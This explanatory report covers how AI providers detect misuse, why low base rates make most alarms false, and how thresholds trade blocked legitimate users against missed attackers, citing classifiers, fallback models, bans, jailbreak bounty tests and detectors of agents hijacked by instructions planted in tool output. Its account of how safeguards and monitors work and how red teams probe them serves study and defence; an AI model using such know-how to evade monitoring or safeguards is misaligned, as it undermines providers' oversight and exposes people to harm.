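# False positives, low base rates and wrongful enforcement in automated AI misuse detection

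## How AI providers look for misuse and how they can get it wrong

Companies that sell access to AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, forbid customers to use them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. To find the few people who do this, providers run automated detectors over all their users' traffic, then withhold answers, warn people or close accounts based on the results. GovAI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists this monitoring as one of five safeguards in current use, along with control over who gets access, filtering of the training data, further training of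 the model, and tests before release.

Detectors miss some people who mean harm and flag some who do not. Someone wrongly flagged may be refused one answer or lose their account.

### One request, from prompt to appeal

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems. A tester might ask Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, to write code that exploits a flaw in a client's server.

Developers train their models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to hold back on dual-use requests, which could serve either good or bad ends. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a default in which the model gives the general public high-level insight that an expert can use but leaves out the steps a novice would need.

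Separate software, which Anthropic calls classifiers, also checks the exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these classifiers as versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained for the job. Several run at once, each looking for one type of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses one classifier to read the prompt and, if necessary, reject it before the model receives it. Another classifier reads the prompt and the answer together and can stop the answer. The checks can also cover material the user didn't type. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions memory, web search results, connected applications and files. The tester could therefore set off a classifier with a log file that she attached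 but never opened.

If a classifier raises a flag, the provider can steer the model by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that goes before the conversation), block the response, or fall back, which means blocking the response and having a less capable model answer instead. The tester may well get a fallback, since exploit generation is among the requests for which Anthropic switches the conversation from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. She sees a notice of the switch, and the older model stays in place until she changes it back. (Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked with no substitute answer.) If Opus 4.8 blocks her too, she can reword the request or apply for verified access, a programme with looser safeguards for people whose work the provider has checked.

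Besides acting on a response, the system can add the flag to a record against the account. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the classifiers log every incident, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to catch conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

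A person may review what the automated system flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer study or dismiss it. OpenAI's general policy page, *Transparency & content moderation*, is less definite and says that the team "may review" flagged content. In the hypothetical system of Clymer and colleagues, a person reviews only the worst incidents, before they are reported to the authorities, and ordinary bans need no reviewer. Some corporate customers have negotiated terms that exclude the provider's staff from the review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme in which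 Anthropic operates the detection but its employees take no part in the human review. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the documentation for its hosted OpenAI models, warns customers that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the flags.

After finding a violation, a provider may send a warning, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones when choosing. If it finds a bannable offence, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* presents bans as rare for ordinary users, applied for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances".

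In the last step, the user can appeal. People banned by Anthropic can still log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. If the provider reverses a ban on appeal, the reversal is called an overturn.

### The vocabulary of error

When a detector judges an account, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a malicious account that the detector flags. A false positive is a legitimate account that it flags. A true negative is a legitimate account that it leaves alone, and a false negative is a malicious account that it misses. The table shows these outcomes for an invented service with 1,010 accounts.

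| | Malicious accounts (10) | Legitimate accounts (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Not flagged | 2 false negatives | 980 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of all accounts, flagged or not, that are malicious. Here it is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%.

Recall is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags. It caught 8 of the 10, so its recall is 80%.

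The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that the detector flags: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. The detector flagged 28 accounts and 8 of them were malicious, so its precision was about 29%.

The threshold is the score above which the detector raises a flag. Classifiers like those Shah and colleagues describe output a probability of harm, and someone has to choose the threshold. If the hypothetical provider lowered its threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the detector might catch a ninth malicious account but flag 40 legitimate ones instead of 20.

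People easily confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts that get flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is 2%, yet 20 of the 28 flags (about 71%) fell on innocent people. The gap between the two figures widens as malicious users become rarer.

The table also depends on knowing who is malicious, which a classifier does not measure. A classifier sorts content by whether the provider has put it in scope. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) therefore defines a false positive as the classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and a false negative as in-scope content that it misses. Anthropic deliberately put dual-use virology in scope for Fable 5, which is more capable than Opus 5. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks Fable 5 a virology question and gets an answer from Opus 5 instead. The classifier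 worked correctly under the scope definition, but she is a false positive under the table's definition, which is based on whether the user is legitimate. A provider could therefore publish a low false positive rate and still turn away many scientists, so readers need to know which definition the rate uses.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

These rates depend on what the provider counts. It can count the messages that its detector wrongly flags, the conversations that contain such a message, or the accounts that have one anywhere in their history, and each choice gives a different figure for the same detector on the same day.

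A false positive rate per message does not show whether a detector occasionally flags many legitimate users or repeatedly flags a few. For example, ten legitimate users might each send 100 messages, ten in each of ten conversations. If the detector wrongly flags one message from each of five users, the false positive rate is 0.5% per message (5 in 1,000), 5% per conversation (5 in 100) and 50% per account (5 in 10). If all five flags instead fall in one conversation of one user, perhaps a toxicologist, the rate is still 0.5% per message but drops to 1% per conversation and 10% per account.

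This kind of clustering is quite likely, because a single misreading can produce repeated flags. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model after a fallback may trigger the same safeguard again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

Recall also depends on the unit, and counting by account instead of by message makes the detector look better. If a malicious user sends 50 harmful messages and the detector catches one, recall is 2% by message and 100% by account. How much the higher figure means depends on what the AI's answers to the other 49 messages contained and how soon anyone acted on the flag.

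OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. A detector that reads whole histories can find such a pattern, but when it is wrong, it flags a person rather than a single message. When businesses build products on a provider's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, all of their customers' messages can arrive under a single account. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across an account reach certain thresholds, so a handful of a business's users could trigger a warning for the whole account.

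### Three different mistakes

A wrongful block or ban can come about in more than one way, and the cures differ.

The detector may misclassify harmless content. For example, the biology classifier may fire when someone asks Fable 5 what a blood test result means. Better classifiers reduce these errors. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train that classifier, added detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained it, so that fewer everyday health questions would trigger it. Some of the remaining blocks are deliberate. Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are very likely benign so that fewer harmful ones get through.

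A detector can also read the content correctly but misjudge its purpose. A penetration tester really does ask for an exploit, but uses it to test a system's defenses. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Reading the request more closely doesn't settle such cases, because capable attackers know about the ambiguity and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The provider would need to know who is asking, and the text seldom includes that information.

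Misread content and misjudged purpose are sometimes hard to tell apart. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security-industry recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs. According to the post, the recruiter was hiring, but the text was full of references to attacks. One could say that the classifier misjudged the purpose, or that it misread the content by taking a résumé for an attack. OpenAI has not confirmed the story, and one such post shows little about how often these errors happen.

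Providers also close accounts for technical reasons unrelated to what the user asked. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, alongside repeated policy violations. It also pauses whole organisations over unusual activity, which can lock out members whose own accounts are in good standing. OpenAI sends warnings for misuse of API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and for abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns. Many of these actions will be right under the rules, but some will be wrong. For example, a location check may place a traveller in the wrong country, an error that neither a better misuse classifier nor proof of the user's profession would prevent. The user sees only a closed account and may well blame the classifier. Anyone who counts overturned bans to judge a misuse detector has to exclude technical closures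 first.

### Why bans appear in safety cases

Besides helping providers keep order on the service, counts of detections and bans can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that such an argument concerns a given context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names four components: the system's safety objectives, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds. AI companies do not yet claim to reach the standard of the older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which covers model training rather than customer misuse, calls safety cases an "aspirational north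 star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

If a model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, its provider doesn't need a detector to prevent one. Shah and colleagues call this argument an inability case, and providers can no longer make it for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity: with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Any argument for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards, and the provider needs evidence that they stop people from misusing it or at least slow them down.

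Bans supply some of that evidence because they slow attackers down. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) tries to obtain answers to harmful requests. The test system notifies the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded total, but leaves their accounts open. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks that keep banned users from opening new accounts. The harder it is to return, the more each ban contributes to the argument. The same checks work just as well against a penetration tester whom the provider has banned by mistake. She has good reason not to evade them, so her only option is the appeal form.

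## Why most alarms are false when malicious users are rare

On the previous section's hypothetical service, about one account in a hundred was malicious and 29% of the detector's flags were correct. Real services probably have a far lower proportion of malicious accounts, and the share of correct flags falls as that proportion falls.

### Counting the flags

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to people who want help causing serious harm, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The provider's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

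The detector flags 90 of the 100 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 legitimate accounts, or about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,090 flagged accounts, 90 are malicious, so precision is about 0.9%, or 1 in 112.

Nothing is broken here. The detector judges 99.9% of all accounts correctly, but there are about 100,000 legitimate accounts for each malicious one, and a tiny share of a huge group outnumbers a large share of a tiny group. (Accuracy is a poor guide in any case. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of these accounts.)

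The same count works for any service. Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of N accounts, bN are malicious, and the detector flags a share R of them, which makes bRN correct flags. The other (1 − b)N accounts are legitimate, and the detector flags a share F of those, which makes (1 − b)FN false ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

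precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Bayes' rule relates a conditional probability to its reverse. Recall is the probability that an account is flagged given that it is malicious, while precision is the probability that an account is malicious given that it is flagged. A detector that catches 90% of malicious accounts has 90% recall, but that doesn't mean 90% of its flags are right.

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

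correct flags / false flags = b / (1 − b) × R / F

In the example R/F is 900, so a malicious account is 900 times as likely as a legitimate one to set off the detector. Before the flag, the odds that an account was malicious were 1 to 99,999. After the flag they are about 1 to 111, so the account is still almost certainly legitimate, even though the flag is strong evidence of misuse.

The formula also shows that lowering the false positive rate would improve precision far more than raising recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth lifts it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 9,999,900 legitimate accounts. That is a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than the original rate. These rates are per account, and the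 same rate per message would flag many more people.

These results assume 100 malicious accounts, which is an invented figure. Nobody knows the true number for any large provider, so the calculation is worth repeating with 10 and with 1,000.

| Malicious accounts in 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 in a million |
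| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 9 in a million |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 90 in a million |

Precision changes almost in proportion to the base rate. The total number of flags rises only from 10,009 in the top row to 10,899 in the bottom one, although the number of malicious users grows a hundredfold. A provider therefore can't work out how many malicious users it has from the number of flags its detector raises unless it knows the false positive rate very precisely.

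### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the designers of these systems had worried about the wrong quantity. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to ignore the rarity of the disease when they estimate this chance, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

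He then imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. It writes a million audit records a day and has one or two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. At two intrusions a day, 20 of the million records come from intrusions, which is a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the system detects every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure falls to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

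Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system much more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He also recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to find. The false positive rate compares them with the number of harmless events, which makes almost any detector look good.

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, so in the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also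 repeated old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The journal version of Axelsson's paper compared the false alarm rate he required with the published results of real detectors. Several had rates ten to a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for known attack signatures did better, and a few came close to the requirement, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the test. Axelsson called the underlying probabilities in his argument subjective and said that as much work remained to prove the task impossible as to prove it possible.

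His base rate of 2 in 100,000 is close to the 1 in 100,000 of the main example, so the two calculations require similar false positive rates, around 1 in 100,000. This isn't independent confirmation, because both base rates are guesses. His reasoning does apply to AI providers, as does his expectation that the problem would get worse, because faster computers produce more harmless records while intrusions were unlikely to grow at the same pace. An AI service that gains millions of ordinary users is in much the same position.

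### Why a good AUROC hides the problem

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

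Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate. Adding a million legitimate users similar to the existing ones changes neither, although it does add false flags.

AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including those that no provider could use. In the main example, a provider that wants half its flags to be right must keep its false positive rate below about 1 in 100,000. False positive rates that low take up a hundred-thousandth of the graph's width, so they can add at most 0.00001 to the area under the curve. Two detectors could therefore have almost the same AUROC even if one caught 90% of malicious users at those rates and the other caught none.

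Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns, and detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls. The paper examined eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

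One of the tested detectors is a simple statistical classifier based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved. Its AUROC was 0.879. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and on new sessions it had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. About half of the test sessions were attacks, and at that rate roughly 80% of its flags would be correct. If attacks make up 2% of sessions, the same detector with the same threshold and AUROC has a precision of only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If they make up 0.1%, its precision is 0.4%.

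Precision also depended on the kind of legitimate sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. With attacks still at 2%, precision was 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. This matters to AI providers because legitimate requests from penetration testers who need exploits or virologists who grow pathogens can also resemble attacks. A provider that measures its false positive rate on everyday chat and applies it to security or biology traffic will overestimate its precision there.

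Better detectors reduced the problem but did not solve it. A small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls reached an AUROC of 0.936, but about three in four of its alerts would still be false at a 2% attack rate. A detector that reads the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms on synthetic test data, but it had learned that data's stock wording. It did no better than chance on recorded sessions from another benchmark. Meta's AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request, still ranked those recorded sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930. Run on an open Llama model, it would have a precision of 9.6% on them at a 2% attack rate. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead raised precision to 32% on the recorded sessions, but precision was only 5.4% on the synthetic data.

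These detectors look for hijacked agents, not malicious customers, and most are much simpler than the classifiers a large provider runs, so their false positive rates are weak evidence about any company's system. But the gap between AUROC and precision follows from the formula and would appear in any rare-event detector whose false positive rate isn't extremely low.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, made the same point with a hypothetical defence against impersonation on voice and video calls. It stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of legitimate calls. If 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% at an attack rate of 0.1% and to 0.9% at a rate of 0.01%, while the AUROC stays the same. The 0.9% figure matches the main example because this defence has ten times the false positive rate and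 faces ten times the base rate, which cancel out. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true one is rarely known.

They also suggest improving precision without changing the detector, by running the check only at risky moments, such as a large money transfer, when attacks are more common. An AI provider could likewise run its most sensitive biology detector only on conversations about biology. This would raise the base rate, but the remaining legitimate users would be the hard negatives, whose conversations are the easiest to mistake for misuse, so part of the gain would probably be lost.

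The base rate calculation can also change which of two detectors is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of several detectors of AI-generated images with a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the combination only 13%, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. This reversed the practical reading of the study's main results. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, reports that the ranking of tools stays the same at every base rate. The two findings are compatible because a ranking by precision depends only on each tool's ratio of recall to false positive rate, which doesn't change with the base rate. A ranking by recall or AUROC can give a different order. Even the top-ranked tool may not be usable. With 1–2% of citations invented, the best tool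 in the *HALLMARK* test raised four or five false alarms for each invented citation it caught.

### Is 8% a realistic base rate?

Some recent work on AI safety accounts for the base rate but assumes a much higher one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict from the first, harmless-looking steps of an agent's plan that it will end in an unethical act. To estimate how the monitors would perform in practice, it assumes that 8% of cases are bad. In its worked example, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones is given 100 queries, 8 of them malicious. It catches about 7 malicious queries and wrongly flags about 9 harmless ones, so 44% of its flags are correct. At the main example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 11,000 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

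Even at 8%, none of the models they tested met both of their targets, a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Perfect precision on this benchmark is also weak evidence about a large service, because its 1,000 plans are too few to reliably distinguish a false positive rate of zero from one of 0.1%, the rate that produced 10,000 false flags in the main example.

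The 8% comes from two collections of chatbot conversations. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled questions that people typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023, and labelled 7.1% of them toxic. Attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content made up 1.75% of the questions. *WildChat* (2024) gathered about a million conversations from a chatbot service that needed no account. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of the users' messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both.

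Toxicity differs from catastrophic misuse. Sexual messages made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in *WildChat*. The paper acknowledges that the service's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write what they wouldn't write under their own account. The figures also count messages, while a ban falls on an account. The *WildChat* percentages are flag rates, which include a classifier's mistakes. Those mistakes may not matter much for toxicity, since a manual check found that most of the messages flagged by only one of the tools were toxic. They matter a great deal when the misuse is very rare. In the main example, the flag rate is 0.1%, a hundred times the base rate.

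Even the measured rate of toxicity varies by dataset. *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection from several chatbots, puts the share of toxic user messages at 2.9%. *WildChat*'s comparison found 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people had chosen to share. *PreAct-Bench* notes in a footnote that the rate of malicious queries is only a stand-in for the rate at which agents misbehave. The 8% figure is surely far too high as an estimate of how many users want help with a biological weapon, since it would mean 800,000 such people among 10 million accounts.

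A provider's own estimates for other rare events give a better sense of scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These people are in distress, and nothing suggests that they are misusing the service, but it seems safe to assume that users planning mass harm are much rarer still. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 57% of the alarms from the detector in the main example would be correct, so most of its alarms in that example are false entirely because malicious users are so rare. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It adds that its system has to accept some false positives to get useful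 recall, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

Safety cases depend on a similar guess. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, experts estimate how many times a year a novice will spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The estimated risk is proportional to that number, so if the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is too. Clymer and colleagues describe the risk model's parameters as highly uncertain.

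### What happens after a flag

Even with a precision of 0.9%, the detector is useful because it narrows 10 million accounts, too many for anyone to read through, to about 10,090 that include 90 of the 100 malicious users. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the flagged accounts would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee.

Whether the false flags are tolerable depends on what the provider does next. If each flag leads to one answer from a weaker model, 10,000 innocent people are slightly inconvenienced, but if it closes an account, they lose access along with the 90 whom the provider meant to stop. Similarly, Ho and colleagues say that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a call back to confirm a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. The provider has to weigh these consequences when it sets the threshold, and it can wait for further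 evidence, such as repeated flags on the same account, before it bans anyone.

Human review is also weak at this level of precision, as Axelsson's example of a security officer shows. If a detector flags 111 harmless accounts for every malicious one, a reviewer who dismissed every case unread would be right 99% of the time.

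## Choosing the alarm threshold and paying for it in blocked legitimate requests

A provider that lowers its detector's threshold catches more malicious users but also flags more legitimate ones. Changing the threshold of a given classifier can't reduce both kinds of mistake.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose the detector in the main example, which covers 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, could run at five thresholds. The figures are invented, and the middle row is the setting used so far.

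| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | False flags | Malicious accounts caught | Extra false flags per extra account caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.001% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| High | 0.01% | 70% | 1,000 | 70 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 90% | 10,000 | 90 | 450 |
| Low | 1% | 96% | 100,000 | 96 | 15,000 |
| Very low | 10% | 99% | 1,000,000 | 99 | 300,000 |

The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because the malicious accounts not yet caught look more and more like everyone else's. Moving from the first row to the second adds 30 false flags for each additional malicious account caught, while moving from the fourth to the fifth adds 300,000.

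Changing the threshold moves the provider along the curve of recall against false flags. A better classifier lifts the curve, so the provider gets more recall for the same number of false flags. Running a second, more expensive classifier on what the first one flags can have the same effect. A provider that announces fewer false positives may have improved its detection or only raised the threshold. If it only raised the threshold, it also misses more misuse.

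### Putting a price on each mistake

A provider can choose a threshold by comparing the harm of a false positive with the harm of a miss. Suppose it thinks, after seeing the evidence, that an account is malicious with probability p. The expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a false positive if it acts, and p times the harm of a miss if it does nothing. Acting has the lower expected harm when the odds p / (1 − p) are greater than the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a miss.

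Those odds are the odds before the evidence, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is from a malicious account than from a legitimate one. Rearranging gives a rule:

act when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss) × (1 − b) / b

Suppose the base rate of misuse is 1 in 100,000 and the provider considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. The right-hand side is then 1/10,000 × 99,999, or about 10. Under that weighting, the provider is justified in blocking an account when the evidence is only ten times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. An account with such evidence has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, so the provider would block about 10,000 innocent people to stop one attacker.

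This provider should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional malicious account caught adds fewer than 10,000 false flags, so it should stop at the middle row of the table. The average would be misleading here, because the low threshold produces only about 1,040 false flags per malicious account caught, but the last six accounts caught added 15,000 each.

A ban requires a much higher likelihood ratio than a block because it harms an innocent user far more. If a wrongful ban is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, a miss is only ten times as harmful as a wrongful ban, and the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 10,000. At that ratio, the account would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being malicious. A flag at the middle threshold has a likelihood ratio of 900, which justifies a block but is far too low for a ban. Only the top row of the table meets the requirement for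 a ban.

That calculation may still overstate the benefit of a ban. If the provider has already withheld the answer, a ban prevents only later attempts, and the person may open another account. If a ban averts only a tenth of the harm assumed, the required likelihood ratio rises to 100,000, so the account must be about as likely to be malicious as not before a ban is justified. No row of the table reaches that ratio, so the provider would need more evidence than a single score.

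| Action | Cost of a miss relative to a false positive | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ban | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Ban that averts a tenth of the harm | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 2 |

The rule's weak point is that it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Nobody has measured this, and it varies from one request to the next. A miss does very little harm if the same answer is in a textbook. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes a draft scheme that can be read as a way to estimate this harm. It scores jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The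 scheme ranks misses by severity but doesn't compare them with false positives, and the rule needs that comparison.

### Fixing a false positive budget

A provider can also set a maximum false positive rate and then choose the threshold that gives the highest recall within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe, and the limit is fairly easy to check. Nearly all ordinary traffic is legitimate, so the fraction of it that gets flagged is close to the false positive rate.

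The budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false positive. A provider with a budget of 0.1% would choose the middle row of the table, accepting 450 false flags for each of the last cases it catches but not 15,000 for each of the next ones. It is acting as if a miss were between 450 and 15,000 times as bad as a false positive. If its next model is more dangerous, the rule that weighs misses against false positives would lower the threshold, but a fixed budget would leave it unchanged.

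Anthropic's researchers used a budget in early 2025, when they were protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to score each answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop the answer partway. They used language models to generate training examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to permit and what to restrict.

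The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and prioritised robustness. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, which is one that reliably gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version for the same field used improved methods to cut the false positive rate to about 1.74%. It also stopped more of a sample of the participants' attacks, so the trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking legitimate requests had probably improved, although the participants hadn't designed those attacks to beat the new version.

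For a third version, limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set explicit limits. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreak attempts while meeting three conditions:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
- On single-turn WildChat questions, it could be at most 5%.
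- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for models' tendency to refuse harmless requests, it could rise by at most 5 points.

They then ran the system on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. In a separate automated test, the model with classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% without them.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily have been 0.2 or 0.6. On a service with a million conversations a day, 0.38 points would mean 3,800 more refusals daily, nearly all of them presumably false positives. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, which the average doesn't show. The 95% recall was measured on attacks that the researchers assembled around ten chosen questions, and these may not resemble what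 real attackers send. Still, the paper reported both recall and false positives for the same system at the same thresholds.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

By June 2026 Anthropic had a much more dangerous model to protect, and it accepted many more false positives. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of vetted partners. Classifiers on Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

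Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 2025 figure of 0.38 points isn't directly comparable, because it measured the increase in refused conversations and covered only chemical weapons. But if the true figure was near 5%, many more people were now running into a classifier.

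The most extreme case was biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and the model had become better at real laboratory problems.

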